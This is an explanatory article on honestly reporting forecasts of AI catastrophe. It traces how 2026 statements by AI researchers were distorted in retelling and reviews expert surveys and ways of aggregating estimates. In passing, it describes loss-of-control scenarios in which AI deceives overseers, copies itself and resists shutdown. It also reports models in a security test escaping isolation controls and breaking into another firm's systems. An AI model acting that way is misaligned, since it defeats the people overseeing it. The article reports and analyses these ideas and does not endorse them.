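# Honest communication of uncertainty and expert disagreement in forecasts of AI catastrophe

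## What do forecasts of AI catastrophe claim, and why are they hard to report honestly?

Forecasts of AI catastrophe are public estimates of how likely artificial intelligence is to cause an existential catastrophe, meaning either human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's control over its own future. Researchers, company executives and critics of the industry have exchanged such estimates for years, ranging from nearly 0% to nearly 100%. Politicians, investors and ordinary readers now respond to these figures too, usually after hearing them second- or third-hand.

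Much of that wider attention dates from September 2026. On the 8th, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. He had spent three years on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model, mostly at Anthropic's rival OpenAI. In a thread on X, he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". His most widely repeated sentence, which said that AI's builders "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the end of the decade", was in the third post, which Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* quoted in full.

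The same evening Evan Hubinger replied that Coxon was correct. Hubinger leads Anthropic's work on making AI systems act in line with human goals, known as alignment science. "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", he wrote, and gave his personal estimate of the probability as ">10% within the next decade." He added that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks.

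In *I Agree With Jacob*, paddo (2026) reports that Coxon's first post had 169 million views by 13 September. Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI in May 2024, with much the same complaint, had reached about 6 million. The blogger attributes the difference to replies from senior people still inside the companies, who confirmed the account. In *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, Lichtenberg (2026) instead cites existing public anger about data centres and what Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade, in which a claim seems more plausible because people keep encountering it. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so the view count is not evidence either way. Hubinger's endorsement is mainly evidence of what people at Anthropic believe. It is weaker evidence of the danger itself, since colleagues work from much the same information.

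Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* recounted that many people took Hubinger's reply, which came weeks before a share sale that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion, for a blunder or for calculated fear marketing. Hall, in *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*, remarked that no public relations team would have approved it. According to the marketing theory, talk of extinction advertises the power of the product and invites regulation that favours the dominant firms. Coxon answered in an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had left two months before any of his equity vested and had nothing to gain from a higher valuation. That is a fair answer for Coxon, but it does not cover Hubinger, who stayed. Better evidence of candour is that AI researchers have been writing about this danger since the mid-2000s, as Goedecke pointed out in *They really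 do think AI might kill everyone*, which is well before either company existed. The belief may still be wrong, and a company may profit from it even if its staff hold it sincerely.

### How the claim changed in retelling

The two posts made different claims. Coxon reported what other people believe, gave no number, and set the date at the end of the decade. Hubinger stated his own belief, with a number, for the period to September 2036.

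Within two days, writers had combined Hubinger's and Coxon's statements. *10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon* (Chen, 2026) joins Hubinger's figure to Coxon's date and attributes the result to Coxon, although the summary under the headline credits each man correctly. *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) quotes Hubinger exactly, then a few lines later restates his words as a greater than 10% chance "by 2030". paddo also quotes the post correctly, then summarises it as over 10% "this decade". Writers probably confuse "the decade" with "the next decade" because the phrases sound nearly alike, though they end about six years apart. The News International's *Anthropic researchers warn 'AI could kill all humans'* (2026) uses both for the same forecast, one in the standfirst and the other in the opening sentence.

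Six years make a large difference to the probability. If the risk is the same every year and comes to 10% over ten years, the yearly risk is about 1.05% and the total by the end of 2030 is about 4.4%, less than half the figure in the headlines. Hubinger gave no yearly breakdown in the post, and someone who expects superintelligence soon might place most of the risk early, so a reporter cannot convert the ten-year figure into one for 2030. The honest course is to keep the original date or to tell readers that the new one is an interpretation. The headline of Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Anthropic's Jacob Coxon quits and calls Code Red* (2026) also has "by 2030", but the blogger explains below it that 2030 is their own interpretation of Coxon's phrase.

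Some writers added a condition to Hubinger's forecast. Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'*, reported the danger as one that arises "without proper safeguards", and Chen wrote of "unchecked" AI development. Neither phrase has any basis in Hubinger's post, which Maxwell's article reproduces. Hubinger gave an overall figure that already allows for whatever safeguards people may build. A reader of Maxwell's version could reasonably conclude that the risk with safeguards is small, which Hubinger did not claim. Maxwell also dropped the "greater than" sign, which turned a lower limit into an estimate.

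Other retellings weakened the claim. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* kept the number in its headline but dropped the date. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* changed "greater than 10%" to "non-zero", which could also mean one in a billion. PBS changed Coxon's "the people building AI" to "some working on AI development", which is probably a more accurate description of the industry. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, thinks a substantial group of laboratory staff hold such views but doubts that they are a majority. But PBS's wording misreports what Coxon wrote and hides an overstatement that readers might have wanted to question.

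Critics of the warning also altered it. Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, presented a forecast as a threat, but a threat requires an intention to do harm, and Hubinger had described an outcome he fears. The AI critic Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, responded to a television interview with Coxon and denied in the full headline that extinction will come "by 2030". Neither post had included that prediction, and someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10% thinks there is a 90% chance it won't happen.

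Lack of space does not excuse these changes. McGreevy (2026), in *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'*, fitted the number, the outcome and the ten-year period into a single headline. Hubinger's own wording was slightly ambiguous. In "I personally think it is >10%", "it" refers to "AI could kill all humans", so read literally, the figure could be the chance that AI becomes *able* to kill everyone. He almost certainly meant the chance that it happens. Headlines about a "10% chance AI could kill" repeat the ambiguity.

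### The vocabulary

P(doom) is an informal term in the field for a person's estimate of the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. People often state theirs without a date or a definition of doom, which some use to mean extinction and others to mean the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Axios in 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". Shendruk defines p(doom) as the probability of human extinction and then lists Amodei at 10–25%, which turns his vague remark into a forecast of extinction without misquoting the number. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher who backed Coxon, wrote of "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)". Benthall (2026) responded in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)* by asking what could be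 similarly bad. A permanent loss of control is one possible answer, but Marks didn't say what he meant.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, roughly, AI that is as good as skilled humans at nearly all cognitive work. Forecasters define it in different ways, and many treat it as the step before superintelligence.

A credence is a degree of belief expressed as a probability, such as Hubinger's figure. Calibration is how closely a person's stated probabilities match how often the events happen. A weather forecaster who announces a 10% chance of rain on a hundred days is well calibrated if it rains on about ten of them. Calibration can only be tested with many forecasts whose results are known, so a single forecast of extinction isn't enough. If humanity survives to 2036, someone who gave extinction by then a 10% chance would have expected that outcome.

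### How AI might cause a catastrophe

People who warn of AI catastrophe describe two broad routes. The first is misuse, in which someone uses AI to design a biological weapon or cripple a country's infrastructure with less skill than they would otherwise need. The second is loss of control, in which a highly capable system pursues aims that its makers did not intend, deceives its overseers, copies itself and resists shutdown. Many researchers worry most about recursive self-improvement, where AI systems build better AI systems faster than people can understand or check the results. These scenarios do not describe current products. Hubinger wrote in a follow-up, quoted by Gaydio, that "the risk from present models is low" and that the worry is superintelligence arising from AI that improves itself. He did not explain how this would lead to extinction, according to the BBC report that Slashdot's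 *Anthropic Researcher Believes More Than 10% Chance AI 'Could Kill All Humans'* (2026) reposted.

### What a forecast has to specify

To understand a forecast of AI catastrophe, a listener needs to know the outcome, the date, any condition, and the evidence behind it. Hubinger's post states the outcome and the date clearly. Even Lambert, who thinks extinction too unlikely to be worth discussing, credits Hubinger for the clarity of "kill all humans". The post's figure is unconditional, and the only evidence it offers is the lack of a plan.

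Paul Christiano, who joined OpenAI's board that same week, made a different, explicitly conditional forecast. He wrote that if people build superintelligence without more robust alignment, he expects humanity to lose control of it permanently, and that in that case "most people could die". The main outcome is loss of control, with mass death as a possible consequence. Christiano gave no date and no probability that the condition will hold. A journalist who set "Christiano expects catastrophe" beside "Hubinger says 10%" would be comparing two statements that have almost nothing in common.

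Both sides leave out evidence more often than anything else. Marcus complained that Coxon had not made his argument explicit, and the Axios editors, who took the warnings seriously, still called them "impossible to validate or appraise". When people do cite evidence, they disagree about what it shows. In July 2026 OpenAI models undergoing a security test got around the controls meant to isolate them and broke into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, an AI start-up. Coxon and Hubinger, as Hall describes it, see such break-ins as early signs of a catastrophe. Others in computer security see a faster version of a problem they have fought for decades. Both groups accept the facts of the incident but disagree about how far to extrapolate from them.

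### Why accuracy is difficult even for careful people

AI has never caused an extinction, so forecasters have no past cases to count. Shendruk contrasts this with aviation, where the odds of dying in a crash are based on a century of records, and concludes that a p(doom) is "a hunch with a percent sign". The contrast is sound, but it doesn't show that a p(doom) is only a hunch, because a forecast without past cases may still be based on reasons that people can examine. Shendruk's objection applies equally to low estimates. Lambert's near-zero estimate for extinction isn't based on past cases either. It depends on an argument that self-improvement will run into human bottlenecks and persistent weaknesses in the models, and that argument needs the same scrutiny as Hubinger's.

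There is also no agreed method for turning reasons into a probability, so two forecasters can agree on every fact and still publish very different figures. Expert estimates vary enormously. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whose estimate of 10–20% is widely quoted, told CNN that anyone who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess". Reporters repeat his range far more often than this caveat.

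Many forecasters also have something at stake. Anthropic and OpenAI staff may gain from a reputation for building powerful technology, and safety organisations raise money by pointing to the danger. People who play down the danger have interests too. Yann LeCun, who considers AI doom much less likely than a nuclear holocaust, founded an AI company, and Lambert acknowledges that, as a supporter of openly released models, he feels exposed to the restrictions that alarm could bring. An interest is a reason to check a claim and to disclose the interest beside it, but it doesn't refute the claim.

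Finally, a forecast of catastrophe, unlike a forecast of rain, can change the thing it forecasts. Within about 48 hours of Coxon's thread, Senator Ted Cruz had called the risk "scary as hell" and a former British Treasury minister had proposed an international treaty on superintelligence. If such a treaty prevented the catastrophe, the warning would look mistaken because people had heeded it. Marcus believes that warnings have had the opposite effect, because a decade of doom talk has drawn billions from investors to the companies the warners fear. Either way, speakers have a motive to choose a number for its effect, and audiences have reason to wonder whether they did.

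### Three ways to fail

Accusations of dishonesty in this debate tend to conflate three different faults. These faults can occur both in warnings (public claims that AI catastrophe is a serious possibility) and in dismissals (public claims that it can be disregarded).

Lying means saying something you believe is false in order to deceive. The crudest version of the marketing theory implies that Hubinger is lying, because it assumes he does not believe his own figure. AI researchers have a long record of holding such beliefs, which counts against the accusation. Coxon's forfeited equity also counts against it in Coxon's case.

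A speaker can mislead by omission even when each statement is true. Coxon accused the industry's leaders of this, writing that many of them "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" and admit their fear in private. Amodei is an awkward example for Coxon because he published a figure of 25% the year before and then told CNN on 13 September, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him." But his phrase "really, really badly" is the kind Coxon described, alarming to an insider and vague to everybody else. People who warn of catastrophe can also mislead this way. If a researcher quotes a probability of extinction without saying that it is a personal guess, many listeners will take it for a measurement.

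A speaker can be overconfident without being deceitful, by sincerely believing a claim more firmly than the evidence allows. Lambert's view of the laboratories is roughly that Coxon is acting in good faith, but that people who work in an atmosphere of "religious energy", and whose early bets on AI repeatedly succeeded, will overrate their next prediction. A sceptic whose confidence rests on years of failed predictions of doom could be overconfident in the same way. Whether a forecast is overconfident doesn't depend on whether the number is high or low, so judging it requires examining the argument behind the number. Much of the commentary in September was about motives, which bear on whether someone is lying but hardly at all on whether the forecast is too confident.

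## How widely do experts disagree, and about what?

Evan Hubinger's estimate, a chance above 10% that AI kills everyone within a decade, is high for AI researchers in general but unremarkable among people who work on AI risk. Since 2022, surveys of informed groups have produced median estimates of the chance of AI catastrophe ranging from about 0.1% to 25%. The surveys ask about different outcomes and dates, which explains part of the range, but the choice of respondents seems to explain more.

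### AI researchers

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, ran the largest of these surveys. In October 2023 it wrote to about 20,000 people who had published in 2022 at one of six leading AI conferences and journals, and offered them $50 each to take part. About 15% responded, or 2,778 people. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reported the first results, and a peer-reviewed version (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) followed in October 2025. AI Impacts asked each participant the first question in this table and one of the other three, chosen at random.

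| What respondents estimated | Answers | Median | Mean | Share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An "extremely bad" long-run outcome such as extinction, assuming that machines come to do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |
| Future AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| The same, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |
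| Human inability to control future advanced AI causes extinction or such disempowerment | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |

Individual answers varied widely. The middle half of answers to the second question spanned 19 percentage points. About 68% of respondents thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, yet nearly half of those people gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance.

The aggregate answers are also logically inconsistent. Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction, so the probability in the last row cannot be higher than the one in the second row. Yet it was higher, by both median and mean, as it had been in the 2022 round. No individual was inconsistent, because each person saw only one of the two questions. Mentioning a specific cause probably made the outcome easier to imagine. The surveyed researchers also gave machines an even chance of outperforming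 people at every *task* by 2047 but at every *occupation* only by 2116, although the two milestones are nearly the same. Grace and colleagues accept that effects this large are a reason not to treat any one aggregate answer as accurate.

Some critics suspect that worried researchers were more likely to reply. The best evidence against this is in AI Impacts' *FAQ* (2025). Respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave a median of 5%, the same as the full sample. The invitation had mentioned only the future of AI progress, and 95% of those who started the survey finished it. So enthusiasts did not produce the 5% median. But the match is a little awkward, because many of the people who had barely considered the subject may have used 5% as a conventional way of saying "unlikely, but I wouldn't rule it out".

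How alarmed the field looks can depend on how a survey words its question. In a 2022 survey of computational linguists, which Grace and colleagues summarise, 36% of 327 respondents agreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. Because "plausible" sets no numerical threshold, this result is hard to compare with a median of 5%.

All these answers predate most of the AI systems now in use. Between the 2022 and 2023 rounds, researchers moved their estimate of when machines would have an even chance of outperforming people at every task 13 years earlier. Over the same period, the share who gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 10% chance fell from 48% to 38%, so shorter timelines did not come with greater pessimism. AI Impacts ran another round in 2024 and said in October 2025 that the results were coming soon.

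### Superforecasters and specialists

Superforecasters are generalists with a strong record in forecasting tournaments. Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought them together with specialists in AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats and existential risk. The 169 participants estimated dozens of risks, exchanged arguments and could earn money by persuading one another. The institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that the superforecasters and specialists disagreed more about AI than about any other danger.

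The median superforecaster put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, the median AI specialist at 3%, and the median general specialist in existential risk at 4.75%. These figures cover only extinction, while most of the AI Impacts questions also counted permanent disempowerment, so the AI specialists' 3% and the researchers' 5% may reflect similar opinions. The specialist samples were also small, and the 95% confidence interval for the AI specialists' median runs from about 0.5% to 10%. Individual answers varied even more, with the middle 90% ranging from about one in a million to 37% after excluding seven people who answered exactly zero.

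Selection affected the specialists more than the superforecasters. About 42% of the specialists had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Many members of that movement regard AI as a leading threat to humanity. About half of the specialists dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. One reader of the announcement argued that a specialist willing to spend months debating the end of the world with strangers is probably more open than most to unorthodox ideas. Nobody tested this, but if true, it would raise the specialists' figures.

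The format of a question may affect estimates of AI risk as much as the choice of people to ask. In a companion study of the public, college graduates gave estimates nearly a million times lower when they answered in odds, with examples of rare events beside the question, than when they answered in percentages. Experts are probably less suggestible, though how much less is unknown. Even a thousandfold shift would be far larger than the difference between the median estimates of the AI specialists and the superforecasters, which is a factor of about eight.

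### People who work on AI risk

In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small gathering for leaders in AI safety and related fields, asked attendees for the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". Fifty-nine people agreed to have their answers published. The median was 25% and the mean 34%, and the middle half of answers ranged from 14% to 50%. The lowest answer was 5%, the same as the median among AI researchers in 2023.

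The organisers acknowledged that people who work on existential risk have usually already decided that it deserves their attention. One critic estimated that the guests represented perhaps 30% of current thinking about AI safety. Respondents also disagreed about what they were estimating, so two people with identical expectations could have given quite different numbers. One put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, and added that such a future might not be bad. Another counted disempowerment only if few or no human values survived.

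*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports an even more extreme result from the audience at a public event at Harvard. Before the event, attendees answered a question adapted from the second one in the AI Impacts survey. Their median answer fell in the 40–60% band, ten times the median among the AI researchers in that survey. Besides the self-selected audience, the paper suggests several reasons for the gap, including the multiple-choice format, the addition of the word "unimpeded" to the question, and two more years of AI progress. The result largely reflects who attends such events and is very little evidence of what experts believe.

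### What has moved since

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares superforecasters with specialists on the 38 of 172 tournament questions that had known answers by then. AI had progressed faster than either group expected. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, an outcome to which superforecasters had given a probability of 2.3% and specialists 8.6%. Across four such AI milestones, superforecasters had assigned an average probability of 9.7% to what happened and specialists 24.6%. Over all 38 questions, which also covered climate technology and weapons, the two groups were about equally accurate.

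Superforecasters have since changed their expectations. The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a regular panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters, and polled it on AGI between 20 April and 11 May 2026. AGI meant a commercially available system that could outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If that happened, the median expected date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. Superforecasters also expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks reliably by 2028, while experts expected this by 2030.

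These dates would be later without the condition that AGI arrives this century. The experts put the conditional probability at 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. If AGI has an 80% chance of arriving this century, the overall probability reaches 50% when the conditional probability reaches 62.5%, somewhere in the later 2050s. This estimate is rough because it combines medians from separate questions. The panelists were also predicting one another's opinions, which is slightly different from predicting AGI. The Institute blurred that distinction in an early report on the panel and then corrected it, according to a comment on *Introducing LEAP*.

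Attendees at the February summit expected AGI much sooner, with a median date of 2033. Their definition was stricter in covering physical work but looser in requiring only that machines *could* do more than 90% of jobs. The difference in definitions probably does not explain the whole gap. The 2026 update gives no figure for extinction, so it is unclear whether superforecasters have raised their estimates of extinction risk along with their estimates of progress.

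### What the two sides disagree about

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) reported in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion in the 2022 tournament had not materially moved either side. The Institute ran a second project in April and May 2023 to find out why. It recruited eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and eleven specialists who were concerned about AI. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and other members of the effective altruism movement had recommended the concerned group. The project defined existential catastrophe as extinction, or a collapse that left the human population or the world economy tiny for at least a million years. A future in which AI ruled over billions of people would not have counted.

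At the start of the project, the median estimate of the chance of AI catastrophe by 2100 was 0.10% among the sceptics and 25% among the concerned participants. Eight weeks later, the figures were 0.12% and 20%. The typical sceptic had spent 80 hours on the project, and the typical concerned participant 31. Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not explain why they still disagreed. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three cited politicians' and the public's new attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

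The participants then looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and might bring their views closer together. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, would find that such systems could operate autonomously and resist being shut down. On average, learning the answer would narrow the 22.7-percentage-point gap between the two sides by about 1.2 points. Both sides expected to keep disagreeing whatever happened by 2030.

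Part of the dispute is about speed. Sceptics expected a longer wait for AI that far surpasses people, and assumed that the world usually changes slowly. Events since 2022 have counted against them on this point. But differences over speed explain only a small part of the disagreement about risk. In the tournament, the people most and least worried about AI agreed surprisingly well on 45 shorter-run indicators. At the 2026 summit, the correlation between when a person expected AGI and their risk estimate was only −0.25, which accounts for about 6% of the variation in risk estimates.

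Experts also disagree about whether AI systems will have **goals of their own** that could lead to human extinction. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people with training or experience in AI and found two clusters of belief. People in one cluster see AI as a controllable tool, think its makers can always switch it off, and consider catastrophic risks overstated. Those in the other expect advanced systems to develop drives towards self-preservation and control. Of all respondents, 51% agreed that such drives would emerge, and 37% agreed that future AIs would be tools without goals.

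The two sides also disagree about how well society will respond, and about whether killing every human would be hard even for a very capable AI. These questions matter most for forecasts of extinction by a fixed date. When the Institute asked about the next thousand years and included severe declines in population or well-being, the sceptics' median rose to 30% and the concerned group's was 40%. So many sceptics accept that AI could go very badly, but doubt that it will cause human extinction, or do so this century. Several also considered their own low estimates worryingly high, and one said that a 1% risk would be "a high risk".

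The deepest difference may be over **how far to trust abstract argument**. The concerned group gave more weight to multi-step theoretical arguments. They pointed out that the arrival of a more intelligent species, humans, had led to the extinction of large mammals on most continents. Sceptics doubted that such arguments predict much. Some evidence supports them: two simple formulas, one assuming no change and the other extending the current trend, beat individual forecasters on the tournament's first 38 questions. But many of those questions concerned rare events or slow-moving quantities, and changes related to AI came faster than the sceptics had predicted. Neither approach has a record that justifies much confidence about an unprecedented event.

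### Is it a matter of familiarity?

Another explanation, from Field, is that many AI experts have never studied the case for concern. A central idea in that case is instrumental convergence, the claim that AI systems with very different aims would tend to pursue the same subgoals, such as staying switched on. Only 21% of the sample knew the idea well or fairly well, and 63% had never heard of it or had only heard of it. (The paper's abstract wrongly gives 21% as the share who had heard of it at all.) Those who knew more were less inclined to call catastrophic risks overstated.

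The correlation was weak, however, at −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. Causation could also run the other way, because people who find the danger implausible have little reason to read about it. About 9% of respondents were AI safety researchers, who are likely to be both familiar with the ideas and worried, and this may explain part of the correlation. When Field gave participants short texts on AI risk, their opinions hardly changed. A short text is no substitute for studying a subject, but the sceptics in the Institute's project spent 80 hours on it and did not change their minds either. Unfamiliarity may well explain why some researchers pay no attention to the issue, but it cannot explain the disagreement among people who have spent weeks on it.

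### Who counts as an expert?

People usually become recognized as experts by being right about things others can check, and nobody has done that for human extinction. The question also crosses several disciplines, because a forecaster needs some view of how AI systems will develop, how companies and governments will behave, and how hard it is to kill eight billion people.

AI researchers know the technology best, but Grace and colleagues caution that their respondents are experts in AI, not in forecasting. Only about a tenth of them had a particular interest in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of catastrophe at 99%, makes a similar point when Field quotes him as saying that a software developer is not necessarily a cybersecurity expert. But the safety researchers in Field's sample, who are Yampolskiy's allies,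 also had gaps in their expertise and knew less than their colleagues about some standard machine-learning methods.

Superforecasters have a record that others can check, but mostly on questions that resolve within about two years. Philip Tetlock, the psychologist who pioneered the study of superforecasting, doubted that forecasts much further ahead would be useful. The tournament's organisers hoped that short-run accuracy would show whose long-run estimates to trust. It has not done so yet, because accuracy on the first 38 questions had almost no correlation with participants' views on existential risk.

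That leaves people who specialise in the risk itself, who know the arguments best. Excluding them because they are worried would be like excluding seismologists from a survey about earthquakes. But many of them went into this work because they already believed the danger was serious, so survey results partly reflect who enters the field.

Their opinions are also not fully independent. In the Institute's 2023 project, both sides said that one of the most informative things they could learn by 2030 was whether their own peers had changed their minds. Learning from trusted peers is reasonable, but it means that 59 answers from people who read and advise one another carry less information than 59 independent judgements would.

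## How should a wide spread of views and thin evidence be put into words and numbers?

A reporter who sums up expert opinion on AI catastrophe usually has room for one number, and the method of calculating it can matter as much as the survey it comes from. Suppose ten experts put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.1, 0.1, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 90%. The table shows three common ways of combining their answers, and how each result would change if one expert took a more extreme view.

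| Method | Result | If one 0.1% became one in a million | If the 90% became 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 3.5% | 3.5% | 3.5% |
| Mean | 17.9% | 17.9% | 18.8% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 3.9% | 2.0% | 5.0% |

The median is halfway between the fifth and sixth answers, so it stays the same however extreme the highest and lowest answers are. The mean is the total divided by ten, and the two most worried experts account for 78% of that total. Without the expert at 90%, the mean would fall to 9.9%. To find the geometric mean of odds, one converts each probability into odds (20% is 1 to 4, or 0.25), multiplies the ten odds together, takes the tenth root and converts the result back into a probability. Very low answers pull this figure down sharply, and a single answer of 0% reduces it to zero whatever the other nine experts think. Such answers are common; in AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey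 on Progress in AI* (2022), a quarter of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome a 0% chance.

The right method depends on what the reader wants to know. The median best shows what a typical expert thinks. The mean suits a decision-maker who assumes that one of the ten is right but has no idea which. The geometric mean of the odds makes more sense if all ten have studied the same evidence and read it slightly differently. If one engineer gives a bridge a 50% chance of collapsing today and another gives it one in a billion, the geometric mean is about one in 30,000, but it would be unsafe to cross without knowing which engineer is mistaken. *Average probabilities, not log odds* defends the mean for a milder case, in which a layperson hears 10% from one expert and 1% from another and doesn't know whom to trust. The mean is 5.5% and the geometric mean is 3.2%.

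None of the ten experts gave 3.5%, 3.9% or 17.9%, and printing any of these figures alone would wrongly suggest that they agreed. An honest summary would include the spread of estimates, which ran from 0.1% to 90%, with half at 2% or lower and four of the ten at 10% or higher. Real groups can be even more divided than this invented one. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the highest superforecaster estimate of the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was about 100 billion times the lowest nonzero estimate.

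*‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* shows how far apart two summaries of the same survey can be. Its author asked 42 people who follow the subject about the probability of six steps, all of which would have to happen for out-of-control AI to cause a catastrophe. Multiplying the average answers gave a risk of 18.7%. The author then modelled the uncertainty at each step and got a best estimate of about 1.6%, with a better than even chance that the true risk is below 3%. The second figure is much lower because a low probability at any one step makes the whole product low.

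The essay concedes that this result depends on quite specific assumptions about how a catastrophe would happen, and that a pessimist could reverse the argument. If most possibilities are low-risk but the average is high, the risk in some of them must be very high. So neither 18.7% nor 1.6% describes the situation well. The more useful finding is that the respondents' answers are compatible with two very different kinds of world, and research into which one we live in would help more than a better average.

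### How "half of AI researchers" spread

In the spring of 2023, a statistic about AI researchers' views on human extinction reached a large audience. Tristan Harris cited it in "The AI Dilemma", a talk he gave with Aza Raskin, his fellow co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology. According to BroBible's *Half Of Artificial Intelligence Researchers Believe AI Could Cause Humans To Go*, Harris said that "50 percent of AI researchers" saw at least a 10% chance that humans would go extinct from their inability to control AI. The physicist Max Tegmark made a similar claim in Time magazine. In *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI*, Tegmark (2023) asked readers to imagine that half of all astronomers gave an approaching asteroid at least a 10% chance of wiping out humanity, then said that half of AI researchers held the same view of AI.

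The source was the 2022 AI Impacts survey. AI Impacts had contacted about 4,271 people who published at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2021, and 738 of them responded, or 17%. It asked three of the questions that it would repeat in 2023, the last two of them to random subsets of respondents:

- An "extremely bad" long-run outcome: the median was 5%, and 48% of respondents gave at least 10%.
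- AI advances causing extinction or similar disempowerment: the median of 149 answers was 5%.
- Human inability to control AI causing the same outcome: the median of 162 answers was 10%.

Harris's version came from the third question. The communications researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt called it false in Techdirt's *Like The Social Dilemma Did, The AI Dilemma Seeks To Mislead You*. Weiss-Blatt cited the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell's finding that only 81 people had answered 10% or more, and objected to presenting them as half of a field with hundreds of thousands of members.

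The small number of answers is the weaker part of this criticism. AI Impacts chose the subset at random, so its size adds noise but no bias. For 81 out of 162, the margin of error is about eight percentage points either way, and the larger 2023 survey found almost the same share, 51%. "Half" was therefore a fair description of the people who responded. It is less certain that it also describes the 83% who did not, so a speaker should at least have said "half of those who answered".

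The changes in wording were more misleading. Both questions about extinction also covered permanent and severe disempowerment, and AI Impacts acknowledged in its 2025 answers to critics that shortening this to "extinction" can mislead. Some respondents wrote that they had other outcomes in mind, and nobody knows how much of their probability was for literal extinction. Neither question specified a date, but an audience that hears of an asteroid will think of something already on its way. The story also left out the quarter of respondents who gave an extremely bad outcome no chance.

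Tegmark's version has a further problem. It referred to AI causing extinction in general, without mentioning a failure of control, so it corresponds to the second question. The median answer to that question was 5%, so fewer than half of the 149 respondents can have answered 10% or more. Katja Grace, the survey's lead researcher, had suggested a simple reason why the two medians differed. People tend to answer in round numbers, and the middle of the group lay close to the divide between those who said 5% and those who said 10% (Grace 2022). A few different respondents could have moved the median from one to the other, which is another weakness of a single summary figure. As a result, speakers could choose between two medians, one twice as high as the other.

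Some retellings were more careful. A television report by Lester Holt, transcribed in *Video Link*, attributed the view to nearly half of the researchers in a survey, which is close to what the survey found. A fully accurate version would be only a little longer: about half of respondents gave at least a 10% chance that humans will fail to control AI and that this will cause extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power. That result is alarming enough that the speakers had little to gain from exaggerating it.

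People can just as easily misread the survey as more reassuring than it is. As AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* explains, a median of 5% means that the researcher in the middle of the group gives an extremely bad outcome a 5% chance. Some people think it means that only 5% of researchers expect such an outcome, which would be much less worrying.

### False balance and false consensus

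False balance means presenting two positions as evenly matched when the evidence strongly favours one. The best-known example is coverage of climate change. *Balance as Bias* (Boykoff and Boykoff, 2004) examined articles from four leading American newspapers between 1988 and 2002. Slightly more than half gave roughly equal attention to the view that people contribute to global warming and the view that it is entirely natural, although climate scientists overwhelmingly agreed that people contribute.

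There is no comparable consensus on AI catastrophe for journalists to misrepresent, but a debate between someone who warns of catastrophe and a sceptic can still mislead. If a television producer invited only the experts at 0.1% and 90% from the example above, viewers would not hear from the seven people in between. They might conclude that they had to choose between near-certain catastrophe and almost no danger, when most of the group believed neither. A broadcaster can avoid this by inviting someone from the middle, or by telling viewers how common each guest's view is and among whom.

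False consensus here means the opposite mistake, presenting a divided group as if it agreed. (Psychologists use the term for people's tendency to overestimate how many others share their opinions.) Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* recalls that the January 2024 headlines about the 2023 survey were all variations on the claim that researchers think there is a 5% chance AI could wipe out humanity. But 5% was only the median answer, and researchers as a group did not share that view.

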